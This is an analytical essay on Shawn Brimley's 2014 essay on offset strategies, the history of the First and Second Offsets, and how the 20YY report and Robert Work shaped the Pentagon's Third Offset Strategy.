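# Shawn Brimley's "Offset Strategies and Warfighting Regimes" and the origins of the Third Offset Strategy

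## What does Brimley's essay argue?

An offset strategy makes up for an enemy's military advantage, usually in numbers, with a different strength, usually technology combined with new ways of fighting. Defence analysts now call America's Cold War reliance on nuclear weapons in the 1950s the First Offset, and its turn to precision weapons, sensors and stealth from the 1970s the Second Offset. In 2014 the US Department of Defense began looking for another, in an effort led by Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, and called the Third Offset Strategy.

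Shawn Brimley's *Offset Strategies & Warfighting Regimes* (2014) argued that the Pentagon should define the military problem it faced before it chose new technologies. Brimley wrote that the United States had twice used technology to avoid having to match a larger enemy in numbers, and that its lead in guided weapons was now running out. The online magazine War on the Rocks published the essay on 15 October 2014, six weeks after a speech in which Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the search for a third offset strategy.

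Brimley advised the Pentagon's policy office and then directed strategic planning on the National Security Council staff. He later became director of studies at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank he had joined at its founding in 2007. He was born in Canada, where he served five years in the army, and died of complications from colon cancer in January 2018, aged 40, according to Newsday's *Shawn Brimley, who led military modernization push, dies*.

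The essay takes its vocabulary from *20YY* (Work and Brimley, 2014), a report the two wrote at the think tank CNAS nine months earlier, when Work was chief executive there and not yet deputy secretary. The report uses the term "warfighting regime" for the dominant way of fighting in a period, set by the main kind of weapon in use. A guided munition is a weapon that corrects its own path after launch to hit its target. A battle network is the set of linked sensors, command systems and weapons that finds targets and directs fire at them. The report's example of an early battle network is the British air defence of 1940. Radar and human spotters watched for bombers, staff in operations centres linked by radio and buried telephone cable decided how to respond, and fighters, guns and barrage balloons carried out the response. The defenders could use the network to see where the Germans were coming,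 but the fighters' machine guns were still inaccurate, so the fighters had to attack in masses.

### Two ways out of the need for mass

Brimley divides all military history into two regimes. In the unguided regime, which runs from thrown stones to the bombers of the Second World War, most projectiles missed, so commanders gathered as many men, guns or aircraft as they could at the point of attack. Brimley says this gave war "an inherent bias toward mass".

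A short calculation gives an idea of how strong that bias was. It is an illustration and appears in neither the essay nor *20YY*, though the accuracy figures come from a chart in Work and Brimley's report. The usual measure of accuracy is circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle within which half of the weapons aimed at a point will land. Suppose that aiming errors follow a circular normal distribution, a bell curve in two dimensions centred on the target. The chance that one weapon lands within a distance r of the target is then 1 − 2^(−(r/CEP)²). Let r be the lethal radius, the distance within which the explosion destroys the target. If n weapons fall independently, they all miss with probability 2^(−n(r/CEP)²). Setting that to 10% gives the number needed for a 90% chance of at least one hit:

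n ≈ 3.32 × (CEP/r)²

The ratio is squared, so halving the CEP cuts the number of weapons to a quarter. The results below assume a lethal radius of 100 feet.

| Air campaign | CEP | Chance that one bomb hits | Bombs for a 90% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 3,300 feet | 0.06% | 3,618 |
| Vietnam | 400 feet | 4.2% | 54 |
| Serbia, 1999 | 90 feet | 57.5% | 3 |

A nuclear weapon increases the lethal radius. At Second World War accuracy, a single bomb has a 90% chance of success if its lethal radius is about 6,000 feet. Guidance instead shrinks the CEP. A bomb with a lethal radius of 100 feet has the same chance of success when the CEP falls to about 55 feet, and Work and Brimley expected future weapons to have a CEP of less than five feet. Both inventions count as offsets because either one lets a small force do what had taken a very large one.

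The largest reduction in the table, from thousands of bombs to dozens, did not come from guidance, since the figures for the Second World War and Vietnam are both for plain gravity bombs. Guidance added accuracy that does not fall off with distance, which Brimley puts at the centre of his account. An unguided weapon misses by more the farther it travels, while a guided one can hit a target anywhere within its range. Forces can therefore spread out, stay back and still concentrate their fire.

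Brimley argues that nuclear weapons stopped working as an offset once the Soviet Union approached nuclear parity, and that planners never found a satisfactory way to use them on a battlefield. Guided weapons replaced them as the offset. He credits William Perry, the Pentagon's research chief in the late 1970s, with driving the investment, and reports that by the mid-1980s Soviet theorists expected the new American systems to have effects similar to those of tactical nuclear weapons. He concludes that the Soviet plan to overwhelm NATO with numbers no longer made sense.

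### The question for planners

Brimley argues that the advantage did not last because others could see it. Quoting speeches by Work and Hagel from August and September 2014, he describes how rivals studied the American victory over Iraq in 1991 and then spent two decades acquiring missiles, sensors and networks of their own. He calls China the "pacing threat", meaning the country making the most progress toward being able to contest American defence strategy. Work and Brimley had written in January that Chinese ballistic missiles could already reach American bases throughout East Asia and aircraft carriers well out into the western Pacific.

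Brimley worries about guided munitions parity, in which an adversary's guided weapons and battle networks roughly match those of the United States. He thinks the Pentagon will be tempted to start with promising technologies and work out a strategy for them afterwards. He argues that it should first ask how to "deter and defeat an adversary that has guided munitions parity", and then buy what it needs to do so.

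Other analysts were divided over this advice. At a House Armed Services Committee hearing that December, published as *The Role of Maritime and Air Power in DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2015), David Ochmanek of the RAND Corporation took Brimley's side. He said the planners of the 1970s started with a specific problem rather than vague thoughts about transforming the force. They wanted to delay the second wave of a Soviet attack in Central Europe, and they looked for equipment that would do it. Andrew Hunter of the Center for Strategic and International Studies doubted that anyone knew where the next war would be. He saw "a real danger of over-specifying the problem", especially if planners specified it only at one end of the range of possible conflicts.

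*20YY* gives Hunter's worry some support. In it, Work and Brimley wrote that nuclear weapons made direct war between advanced states relatively unlikely and that irregular wars would be more common. The closest Brimley's essay comes to a reply is its argument that the technology spreads. Russia, Iran, North Korea and Hezbollah were all fielding guided weapons, so a force built to cope with China's would be ready for the same weapons elsewhere. That is a reasonable answer about missiles, but it is less relevant to a war against insurgents with rifles and roadside bombs.

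Brimley divides the main question into several smaller ones, including how American carriers can strike from beyond the range of enemy missiles and how American battle networks can keep working while an enemy attacks their communications. He expects superiority in cyberspace to be a precondition for success everywhere else. He also asks how defence against guided weapons can become affordable, which he measures by the cost-exchange ratio, or what a defender spends to stop an attack compared with what the attacker spends to make it. In an example from Work and Brimley, a defender fires two interceptors at $10 million to $15 million each, spending $20 million to $30 million to stop one ballistic missile. They call this a losing proposition over a long exchange, but they don't give the missile's price in that passage, and their conclusion holds only if it costs less than the two interceptors.

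### The proposals

Brimley's first answer is robotics. He suspects that unmanned and increasingly autonomous systems will be a critical part of fighting an enemy with parity in guided munitions, and he says the armed forces have only begun to explore them. He adds that guided munitions are themselves "only very simple robots".

The comparison is fairly literal. A homing torpedo detects the sound of a ship, calculates which way to turn and moves its own rudder. Testifying to Congress seven weeks after the essay, Brimley (2014), in *The Third Offset Strategy*, credited the idea to his CNAS colleague Paul Scharre in a footnote. Scharre and Horowitz (2014), in *Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, made a similar point that November, writing that homing munitions have had some autonomy since the Second World War and that nearly every modern military uses them.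 CNAS (2021) described "fire-and-forget" munitions as weapons that can complete an attack entirely on their own once a person has fired them.

If the remark is right, guided weapons and robotic ones differ only in degree. More computing power improves a weapon's ability to recognise objects and select actions, and at some point people stop calling it a munition. This makes a robotic future more believable, since a primitive form of it has existed since 1943. It is less reassuring for American planners, because a country that has reached parity in guided munitions already has the simple robots from which better ones will be developed.

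Brimley also expects a technological lead to be harder to keep than in the 1970s, when the Pentagon could sponsor an advance in electronics and have it to itself for a while. Commercial and industrial investment in robotics already exceeded military spending, and anyone would be able to buy the underlying technology. He therefore wants the Defense Department to adopt commercial inventions and develop new ways of fighting with them, both quickly. Scharre (2014) had made the same point more sharply in May in *Robotics on the Battlefield*, writing that the winner would be whoever "figures out how best to use" the technology, not necessarily whoever developed it first.

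The essay mentions neither artificial intelligence nor human-machine teaming, which means dividing military tasks between people and machines according to what each does better. It refers only to autonomy, growing computing power and the "smarts" in smart weapons. Both ideas appear in *20YY*, which uses chess teams of people and computers as a model for combat, so Brimley already knew of them when he wrote the essay.

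He also recommends directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, which damage targets with a beam. They would improve the defender's cost-exchange ratio. A defender facing salvos of missiles runs out of money or interceptors, whereas a laser with enough electricity can keep firing at a low cost per shot. He recommends better power supplies and batteries too, partly so that robotic aircraft and submarines can stay out for long periods.

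Brimley wants the United States to keep investing in new technology, as it did in the 1970s, but to loosen export controls for allies and partners. He argues that advanced technology is spreading anyway. Many of the controls date from the 1970s effort to keep new technology out of Soviet hands.

Brimley's last proposal is that the Pentagon study how new weapons would affect crisis stability, meaning how little either side in a crisis would gain by striking first. He argues that guided weapons favour the attacker because long-range precision strikes are very hard to stop. Each side's missiles and battle networks are also good targets for the other side's missiles. So when two countries near parity confront each other, either may decide that it will lose any weapons it doesn't use soon. Brimley calls this a "use or lose" dynamic. He adds that the danger can arise even if a country only believes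 it is close to parity, and that it grows as more Asian states buy guided weapons.

The reasoning holds up well, but it applies more widely than Brimley suggests. A country far behind the United States, with a few exposed missile launchers, also has reason to fire them before it loses them. Restoring American superiority would not remove that incentive and might strengthen it. Brimley asks planners to examine the problem but does not say what they should do if a weapon that helps to win a war also makes one more likely.

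### Congress and *While We Can*

Brimley's written statement to a House subcommittee on 2 December 2014 largely repeats the essay, as he acknowledges in its first footnote. The changes are small, and most of them soften the essay's claims. He dropped the word "checkmate", described guided weapons as a key element in answering the Soviet challenge instead of "the answer" to it, and wrote that new technologies "can" alter the course of history, not that they do. He seems to have decided that he had attributed too much to a single cause. He also added a passage arguing that the matter is peculiarly American because no other country needs to send and sustain forces across oceans to protect its interests.

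Brimley was more specific before the House Armed Services Committee. According to the transcript, he told members that American forces needed larger munitions stocks, enough to fight several rounds against an enemy firing salvos of guided weapons. He also described a planned carrier-based drone, UCLASS (Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike), as a test of the Pentagon's seriousness. The Navy had not yet decided whether the drone should be able to enter heavily defended airspace. Brimley said carriers would be in service for more than 40 years regardless of current opinion, so the question was which aircraft would fly from them. Hunter was wary because long-range stealthy aircraft are expensive, and buying them to keep carriers useful could be the kind of spending an adversary hopes to provoke. He preferred to attack the enemy's ability to find the carrier.

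When the chairman asked for two mistaken assumptions in American planning, Brimley named the assumptions that the United States would keep its dominance in guided weapons and that it could start late in robotics and catch up. He said that autonomy was "happening in Silicon Valley" and overseas, and that the Pentagon had roughly five years to move decisively.

A year later, Brimley (2015) retold the history of the two offsets at greater length in *While We Can* and then examined two cases, the aircraft carrier and infantry combat. In 1996 the United States sent two carrier groups toward the Taiwan Strait at little risk, but since then China had acquired missiles that could threaten them. Over the same period the Navy had come to value how many flights a carrier could launch more than how far its aircraft could fly. Air wings could strike at about 1,000 nautical miles for most of the Cold War,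 but their average range had fallen to less than 600 without refuelling. In infantry combat, guided weapons were only beginning to appear. Brimley described a two-pound guided missile, fired from a rifle-mounted grenade launcher, that could land within five yards of a target a mile and a half away. Once both sides have such weapons, hills and walls give soldiers much less protection.

Brimley uses these cases to derive six traits for future forces: range, persistence inside contested areas, disaggregation into smaller units, dispersion, mass and concealment. He includes mass, even though both offsets were ways of doing without it, because accuracy gives neither side an advantage when both have it. If both need only one weapon per target, the side with more weapons can hit more targets and has more left over to overwhelm the other's defences. Brimley concludes that battles between equals will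 depend, as they did for most of history, on which side can field more, and he doubts that the United States would do well in a contest of numbers. In a footnote, he cites Scharre's work on robotic swarms as a possible way to compete. Robots then matter partly because they could be numerous, which is a different argument from the one about smarter munitions.

*While We Can* is more guarded than the essay in other respects. Brimley warns against overstating the decline: American forces would remain the most capable in the world and could still win, but would lose more lives and spend more money doing so. Machine learning now appears once, in a list of technologies that commercial firms are developing alongside the military. Brimley also no longer expects any advantage to last. He estimates that guided weapons gave the United States an advantage for several decades, but says planners should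 assume that rivals will match any new military technology within ten years. Ten years is a short time in weapons procurement. Robert Martinage of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, who testified beside Brimley in 2014, had complained that new equipment was often nearly obsolete by the time the armed forces received it.

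## Does the history of the first two offsets support the argument?

Brimley's case for a third offset depends on the first two having worked. Documents from both periods confirm his claim that American leaders twice chose technology over matching Soviet numbers. His claims about what that choice achieved are less well supported.

### Eisenhower's New Look

The First Offset is a later name for the New Look, President Dwight Eisenhower's defence policy. On 30 October 1953 Eisenhower approved NSC 162/2, a secret paper in which the National Security Council (1953) considered how to meet the Soviet threat without seriously weakening the American economy. The federal government had just run a deficit of $9.4 billion, although tax rates were close to their Second World War peak. The council wanted enough strength to deter the Soviet Union "at the lowest feasible cost".

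It did not expect NATO's armies to provide that strength. The council thought a full-scale Soviet attack would overrun Western Europe, and that even with the planned German troops, NATO would lose much of the region at the start. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), a RAND Corporation study, puts the Soviet advantage in ground forces at nearly three to one over the United States and its key allies. Eisenhower believed that tripling American forces in Europe would cripple the economy, and the allies could not or would not make up the difference. The council therefore made atomic retaliation the main deterrent and looked to allies for most of the troops needed against local attacks.

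This succeeded in saving money. Even Jackson (2014), in *Superiority at any Price*, a critical essay that War on the Rocks published two weeks after Brimley's, accepts that nuclear weapons allowed Eisenhower to cut conventional forces. Deciding how to use them was harder. The council had written that in a war the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions". Before the end of the year, Smith (1953), in *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Smith) to the President*, reported that the State and Defense Departments disagreed about what the sentence meant.

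The Army redesigned itself for a nuclear battlefield and soon regretted it. Hasik's *Beyond the Third Offset* (2018) describes the "Pentomic" plan of 1956, which replaced the three brigades in each infantry division with five smaller battle groups and removed a layer of command. The groups would spread out so that more of them survived an atomic strike. But each commander had more units to direct, and the radios of the time were not good enough for the job. The doctrine also relied on equipment that the Army did not yet have. By 1965 every division had gone back to a structure like that of the armoured divisions of the Second World War.

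The council had also predicted that once both sides had plenty of atomic weapons, neither would want to start a general war, and the threat of one would be "less available as a sanction against local aggression". Jackson argues that this happened almost immediately. In the crises of 1954–55 and 1958 over islands near the Chinese coast, the doctrine did not deter China, which took the Dachen islands from Taiwan, and a nuclear reply would have been far out of proportion to the stakes. Jackson also says that the strategy gave the Soviet Union a reason to strike first, led some American officials to propose preventive attacks while the United States still had the advantage, and pushed China and eventually North Korea to build nuclear weapons.

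Brimley is convincing about credibility, since Eisenhower's own advisers foresaw the problem. His claim that the New Look drove an arms race with the Soviet Union needs qualification. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years before the New Look, so it already had reasons to build more.

Brimley acknowledges that the nuclear advantage faded quickly but doesn't mention that the people who adopted the strategy expected this. They accepted disadvantages later in exchange for some years of cheaper defence. A third offset on this model would also be temporary. Brimley came close to this conclusion a year later, when he told planners to expect rivals to catch up within ten years.

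Robert Work makes a stronger claim for the New Look. He told Manea (2018), in *The Role of Offset Strategies in Restoring Conventional Deterrence*, that it worked, citing a change in Soviet invasion plans. Soviet forces would attack without nuclear weapons in successive waves, or "echelons", break through NATO's front and send an armoured group deep into its rear before NATO's leaders could bring themselves to use nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that Soviet planners took the nuclear threat seriously, and also evidence that they were looking for a way around it. It doesn't show whether they would have invaded without that threat.

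### The program Perry did not start

Brimley moves straight from nuclear weapons to guided ones, skipping President John F. Kennedy's strategy of Flexible Response, which came between them. Kennedy argued that the New Look left a president with too few choices short of nuclear war, and he wanted conventional forces that could answer smaller attacks. Gentile and colleagues point out that the new choices also made it easier to take the first steps into Vietnam.

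The research behind the Second Offset grew out of Kennedy's strategy of Flexible Response. According to FitzGerald (2014), in *Technology strategy then and now*, the Long-Range Research and Development Planning Program (LRRDPP) had to work out what changes in military research "were implied by" that strategy.

Brimley gets the origin of this program wrong. He calls it a task force that William Perry "stood up in the late 1970s". Six days later, in the same series of articles, his CNAS colleague FitzGerald dated it to 1973–74. FitzGerald said it was led by the Defense Nuclear Agency and the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon's office for high-risk research, now called DARPA. RAND's history also puts the program's start in the early 1970s. Lukasik (2007) said he was ARPA's director from April 1971 to December 1974, which covers the study, and the study's draft summary report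 is dated 7 February 1975. Perry did not become the Pentagon's research chief until 1977.

The study came several years before the strategy, and Perry inherited its results. The date matters because Brimley offers the episode as a model, and in his version a senior official sets up a study that leads to the weapons.

It did begin with military problems, as Brimley wanted the new one to. FitzGerald reports that the team analysed seven possible conflicts and picked out ten areas of technology, including sensors for guiding weapons, cruise missiles, remotely piloted vehicles, integrated circuits and packet communication, the method the internet now uses to send data. The team asked for about $2.7 billion over various periods, when the Pentagon's research budget for 1975 was $8.6 billion. Its main conclusion was that very accurate conventional weapons could deter an attack as effectively as tactical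 nuclear ones.

In its seven scenarios, the 1973 team was specific about several problems at once. This fits poorly with Ochmanek's description of a single problem in Central Europe and with Hunter's fear of specifying the problem too closely.

The Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 made the work more urgent. Some armoured units lost half their strength, and American observers blamed precise aiming and guided missiles. *Transformation and Transition*, a study written for DARPA (Van Atta, Lippitz and colleagues, 2003), adds that Soviet-designed air defences did well against American-built jets, as they had in Vietnam. This complicates Brimley's picture of a Soviet force that relied on mass and an American one that relied on guidance, because the Soviet Union already had working guided weapons and was supplying them to others. Brimley treats stealth as an aid to guided munitions, but it was also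 a response to Soviet guided weapons.

Perry's main contribution was to turn research into equipment. He and Harold Brown, the defense secretary, built a strategy around work that DARPA had already begun. In 1978 Perry told Congress that precision weapons could "shift the competition" to an area where the United States had a lasting advantage, so it would not have to compete "tank for tank, missile for missile".

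Brimley is right that Perry drove the investment, and the stealth aircraft is the clearest case. The Air Force saw little use for a plane with limited speed and manoeuvrability that could fly only at night. After two small test aircraft flew successfully, Perry started the program that produced the F-117A, chaired its review panel himself and skipped the usual prototype stage to get the first aircraft within four years. Work also credits Perry too early, saying that he ordered the Assault Breaker project in 1976, a year before he took office.

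### What the Soviet generals believed

Assault Breaker was DARPA's attempt to destroy Soviet tanks far behind the front. An airborne radar would find the tanks and guide a missile toward them. The missile would then release smaller munitions that each homed in on a target. In a test in New Mexico in December 1982, a missile released five of these munitions over five tanks, and all five scored direct hits.

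That same year the Army published a new doctrine, AirLand Battle. Its predecessor, the Active Defense doctrine of 1976, had relied mainly on existing equipment. Under AirLand Battle, commanders would use better surveillance and more precise weapons to attack the later Soviet echelons while other troops fought the first. Work explains that corps commanders would strike forces 72 hours away, division commanders would strike those 24 hours away, and battalion commanders would handle the close fight.

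According to Work, the Soviet Union held a war game in 1979 to find out what such weapons would do, and the results suggested that NATO could break up an attack without using nuclear weapons. In 1984, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, made the comparison with tactical nuclear weapons that Brimley cites. Soviet theorists called the combination of sensors, command systems and guided weapons a "reconnaissance-strike complex". Work says it convinced the General Staff that an invasion would probably fail.

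This is the best evidence for Brimley's account, because deterrence depends on what the other side believes. But the complete system that impressed Soviet theorists existed only in tests. Van Atta and colleagues found that the Air Force and the Army each took the parts they liked. The radar aircraft and the Army's missile were ready for the 1991 war against Iraq, while the homing munitions were only beginning to enter service in 2003. Gentile and colleagues say that AirLand Battle never depended on hypothetical technology. Van Atta (2003), in *Technology Convergence and Disruptive Technology*, recorded one unattributed opinion that Assault Breaker had "no impact" on the doctrine.

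If these weapons deterred the Soviet Union in 1984, they did so mostly because Soviet planners expected the United States to field them later. That is possible, and the planners had good reason to think the Americans could build what they had tested. But a general who wants money for new weapons has a reason to call the enemy's formidable, so Ogarkov's statement alone does not establish that the General Staff had given up on an invasion.

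Brimley summed this up as "Checkmate". Perry made a more modest claim. Manea quotes him as saying in 1997 that containment, deterrence and the offset strategy together made up a "holding strategy", which prevented another world war until the Soviet system collapsed from its own contradictions. Perry's account fits the evidence better than Brimley's.

### Desert Storm as proof

The Pentagon designed the new weapons to fight the Soviet army but used them instead against Iraq's, in Operation Desert Storm in early 1991. The American-led coalition beat what was then the world's fourth-largest army in six weeks and lost few of its own troops. Perry wrote that year of a "revolutionary advance" in military capability.

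Some of the evidence supports his argument. The F-117A flew against the same type of Soviet air defences that had caused so much trouble in Vietnam and 1973, and helped the coalition win control of the air early. But Van Atta and colleagues report that manned aircraft could not find and destroy Iraq's mobile Scud missiles despite a huge number of flights. That failure suggests that hunting missiles would go badly in a war with China, which has far more of them and, as Hasik notes, nearly a continent in which to hide them.

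Sceptics also point out that under 10% of the munitions American forces used in 1991 were guided. This is less damaging to the argument than it looks, because a small share of guided bombs can score most of the hits. Suppose that 8 bombs in every 100 are guided and each has a 90% chance of hitting a small target, while the other 92 are as accurate as the Vietnam-era bombs in the table above, with a 4.2% chance. The guided bombs would score about 7.2 hits and the unguided ones about 3.9, so 8% of the bombs would account for roughly two-thirds of the hits. This calculation is only an illustration, because by 1991 bombing aids were better and many bombs were dropped on large areas of dug-in troops. *20YY* doesn't make clear how quickly the guided share grew afterwards, as it gives about 30% for the 1999 war over Serbia in its text and 69% in a chart.

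A more serious objection is that Iraq was a weak opponent. Gentile and colleagues list its army's structural problems among the reasons for the outcome, along with the coalition's unity, leadership and logistics. They also cite the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who argued that technology and a wide gap in skill together produced the result. Iraqi units prepared their positions badly and often failed to post forces to warn of an attack, which left them exposed to American tank crews with better sights. A skilled army with the same equipment would have been less exposed.

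Biddle's argument makes Desert Storm poor evidence for what would have happened in Germany in the 1980s. It is less of a problem for Brimley's claim that the advantage was running out, because Russia and China could have misread the reasons for the victory and still built the missiles.

### Names and missing battles

Gentile and colleagues raise two general objections to the offset story. First, the numbered labels came afterwards, mostly from advocates of the third offset, and nobody in Eisenhower's government used the term. Second, because the Warsaw Pact never invaded, no one can show that either strategy would have stopped it. CSDS (2025), a research centre in Brussels, still presents the first two offsets as precedents.

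The complaint about labels is weak in the case of the Second Offset. Hasik writes that Brown himself called it the "Offset Strategy" and used the word "offset" 15 times in one annual report to Congress. In that report, published in January 1981, Brown described technology as a way to "help offset numerical advantages of an adversary". The 1953 policy paper does not use the word as a name for its strategy, but its reasoning about money, troops and atomic weapons is much the same.

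The absence of a Soviet invasion is harder to interpret. Work can fairly say that this is what a successful deterrent would produce, but we would also expect it if Soviet leaders never intended to attack. In 1953 the National Security Council already thought a deliberate general war unlikely, and American retaliation was only one of its four reasons. The others were Moscow's uncertain chances of winning, the change of leadership after Stalin's death and unrest in Eastern Europe.

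A sequence of two offsets also leaves out failed attempts to use new technology to fight differently, such as the Pentomic division and Future Combat Systems, a family of 14 manned and unmanned Army systems on a single network. In 2008 independent reviewers called the network's stability "an unresolved technical challenge", and the Pentagon cancelled the program the next year. Brimley's precedents show that an offset can be a sensible choice, but they are little evidence of how often such attempts succeed.

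The history of the first two offsets gives some support to Brimley's advice to define the problem before choosing the technology. Gentile and colleagues contrast the Second Offset, which addressed specific threats on a European battlefield, with the modernisation programs of the 1990s and early 2000s, which were not designed with a comparable enemy in mind. A clear problem was not enough by itself, however. The designers of the Pentomic division also had one, but their radios could not keep up with five battle groups.

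## How much did 20YY and the essay shape the Third Offset Strategy?

Robert Work co-wrote *20YY* in January 2014 and took charge of the Pentagon's new strategy a few months later, so a resemblance between the report and the strategy is unsurprising. It is hard to tell how much the report added to ideas Work already held, or whether Brimley's essay added anything to an initiative already under way.

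### From 20XX to 20YY

The name *20YY* and much of the thinking behind it come from Pentagon war games. In November 1993 the defence analyst Michael Vickers drafted a paper for the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's in-house think tank, about a future war between large states with equally good guided weapons and battle networks. The office then sponsored the "Future Warfare 20XX" games, which ran from 1995 to December 2000. The organisers left the year blank to avoid arguments about dates, but players assumed it was between 2025 and 2030. The organisers modelled the opponent on a rising China, according to Gentile and colleagues, and gave a large role to unmanned vehicles with some autonomy.

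Work and Brimley list three conclusions from the games: nuclear weapons would keep conventional wars limited, attackers would have the advantage over defenders, and forces would need stealth to survive. In *20YY* they accept that attackers have the advantage but offer an alternative to stealth, which is to field so many cheap machines that losing some does not matter.

The division of history into unguided and guided warfare, which is at the centre of Brimley's essay, was not new either. In an endnote, Work and Brimley trace much of it to a year of discussions between Work and Barry Watts, his colleague at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), in 2006, about eight years before the essay appeared.

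The forecast in *20YY* rests on four trends. Guided weapons were spreading to more states and armed groups. American forces were shrinking as people and crewed machines became more expensive. Unmanned systems were becoming cheaper and more capable. Once both sides had accurate weapons, numbers would again matter in battle.

Work and Brimley are most specific about costs. Pay and benefits for each active-duty service member rose 57% after inflation between fiscal years 2001 and 2012, or 4.2% a year. They warned that even if growth slowed to its usual 2.6%, personnel could take 46% of a flat or falling defence budget by 2021. New crewed aircraft such as the F-35 also cost much more than the planes they replaced. If battles required greater numbers and the country could not afford more crews, the extra numbers would have to come from uncrewed machines.

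They proposed building some of these machines "to be lost in combat". A swarm of cheap drones could use up an enemy's expensive interceptors, jam its radars and find targets, while people at a distance authorised lethal attacks. The swarm would also lose strength gradually. Suppose a crewed aircraft has a 30% chance of being shot down, and so does each of 100 drones. The aircraft's mission fails 30% of the time. The swarm loses 30 drones on average, and about 98% of the time it keeps between 60 and 80.

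That calculation assumes that the enemy has to shoot down each drone separately, but a jammer or a hacker might disable all of them at once. Work and Brimley warned that an enemy who dominated cyberspace could even take control of unmanned vehicles. In *20YY: The Future of Warfare*, an article published a week after the report, Scharre and Brimley (2014) described a hacker's recent demonstration of a drone that could take over other drones. Work and Brimley also conceded that some unmanned aircraft able to enter defended airspace might cost as much as crewed ones, although they expected savings on training and operations.

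Work and Brimley also expected commercial firms to lead in computing, artificial intelligence and small power systems, an argument Brimley later repeated in his essay. To show how other countries might surprise the United States, they pointed out that a Japanese team had just dominated a DARPA-sponsored rescue-robot competition. They thought robotics might even weaken the link between military power and population, which would benefit small, rich allies such as Singapore and Qatar.

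*20YY* warns that one side could misread the other in a crisis. This differs from the "use or lose" problem in Brimley's essay, which gives a country a reason to strike first. Over decades, the crews of ships, submarines and aircraft had developed habits that helped prevent accidents from becoming wars, but no such habits existed for drones. In September 2013 a Chinese military drone flew toward the Senkaku islands, which Japan controls and China claims. Japan sent up F-15 fighters, and the two governments exchanged heated statements about using force. Work and Brimley thought such encounters would become more dangerous when neither side's craft had a person on board.

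### From the report to the Pentagon

| Date in 2014 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 January | CNAS publishes *20YY* |
| 1 May | Work becomes deputy secretary of defense |
| June | Work and his aides draw up five lines of effort |
| 5 August | Work speaks at the National Defense University |
| 3 September | Hagel calls for a third offset strategy in Newport |
| 15 October | War on the Rocks publishes Brimley's essay |
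| 15 November | Hagel launches the Defense Innovation Initiative |

Work drew up his plan with two aides, Greg Grant and Ylli Bajraktari. According to Gentile and colleagues, he wanted the government to treat China and Russia as competitors instead of potential partners, and the armed forces to develop new ways of operating. He also wanted to revive the LRRDPP, the research-planning program of the 1970s, and to test ideas in more war games. The last part of the plan was to decide which new weapons to reveal as a deterrent and which to hide for use in war.

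Work hinted at the plan early, in an August speech. Cronk (2014), writing for the Pentagon's news service, led with Work's advice that students become "strategic-level leaders". Eight days later, in *Can America Maintain Its Military-Technology Edge?* (2014), CNAS instead reported that Work had spoken of the need for a third offset strategy, and explained the first two.

Hagel (2014) publicly backed the search in September, telling a defence-industry audience in *Defense Innovation Days Opening Keynote* that he had asked Work to develop "a third, game-changing offset strategy". He said Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, would convene a new LRRDPP to protect the American lead for several decades. He added that the Pentagon could no longer assume it would be the only source of major breakthroughs. Gentile and colleagues say little about what the revived program did because its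 work is secret, but Work told them he regarded "Third Offset" as shorthand for it. In hindsight, he thought the program's name, or the name Hagel chose in November, might have provoked less resistance than "Third Offset".

Brimley quoted both speeches in October and found it "encouraging" that Work and Hagel were making the same case. But one of the passages he quoted from Work's August speech repeated part of *20YY*, which Brimley and Work had written together. *20YY* described innovations "spurred by the intense military-technical competition with the Soviet Union" and listed five areas in which they had spread. Work's speech used the same phrase and listed the same five areas in the same order. Brimley told readers that he had written a report with Work, but he did not point out the repetition. The "emerging consensus" he described was partly an argument that he and Work had made at a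 think tank and that Work had then taken to the Pentagon.

In November Hagel announced the Defense Innovation Initiative in a memo and a speech, and put Work in charge of the panel of senior leaders that would direct it. Two days later, FitzGerald and Brimley (2014), in *Press Note*, told journalists that the initiative had been taking shape since Work's confirmation. They disclosed that Work had been their chief executive at CNAS, but Fryer-Biggs (2014), in *Pentagon's new technology strategy takes shape*, had also traced the plan to Work's arrival. By either account the initiative began months before the essay, so Brimley was explaining and promoting something that already existed.

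The essay was part of a larger campaign. It opened "Beyond Offset", a series that CNAS ran with War on the Rocks. Brimley and FitzGerald directed the project. Its co-chairs were Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon policy chief who now led CNAS, and William Lynn, a former deputy secretary of defense who now ran the American arm of the defence company Finmeccanica. The project therefore had close ties to both the Pentagon and the defence industry. But Brimley and FitzGerald cautioned in the same note that the initiative might prove "merely fodder for talking points" and that it would need support from Congress.

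### Where the ideas came from

CNAS calls *20YY* the "intellectual foundation" of the strategy. CNAS published the report and used to employ Work, so it has an interest in that claim. Gentile and colleagues, who have less at stake, consider the last section of *20YY* to be in many ways a summary of the Third Offset. In that section, Work and Brimley urge the Pentagon to prepare for robotic warfare before other countries outpace its bureaucracy.

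Work's later remarks support the connection. At a CNAS forum on the Third Offset Strategy in January 2015, he called the United States "an aggressive first mover" in guided weapons, as he and Brimley had in *20YY* (Work and Palomeros, 2015). In his 2018 interview with Manea, he still explained the first two offsets as two ways out of unguided warfare.

But this mostly shows that Work's views stayed consistent. He had reached some of the main conclusions well before *20YY*. At his confirmation hearing for a senior Navy post in 2009, he told senators that the country was "on the cusp of a revolution in unmanned technologies". He might well have brought the same ideas to the Pentagon in 2014 even if he had never written the report. Gentile and colleagues say that he credited his year at CNAS with giving him room to think away from the department. That suggests *20YY* had a more modest role,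 as a way for him and Brimley to organize and publish his ideas.

Work himself credits Paul Kaminski, who had been William Perry's special assistant in the 1970s and a leader in developing stealth, with the offset idea. In a talk posted on YouTube on 22 January 2014, the day *20YY* came out, Kaminski described how the United States had twice used an "offset strategy" against the Soviet Union. Work told the RAND researchers that the talk brought the term to his attention and gave him the basic idea of a third offset.

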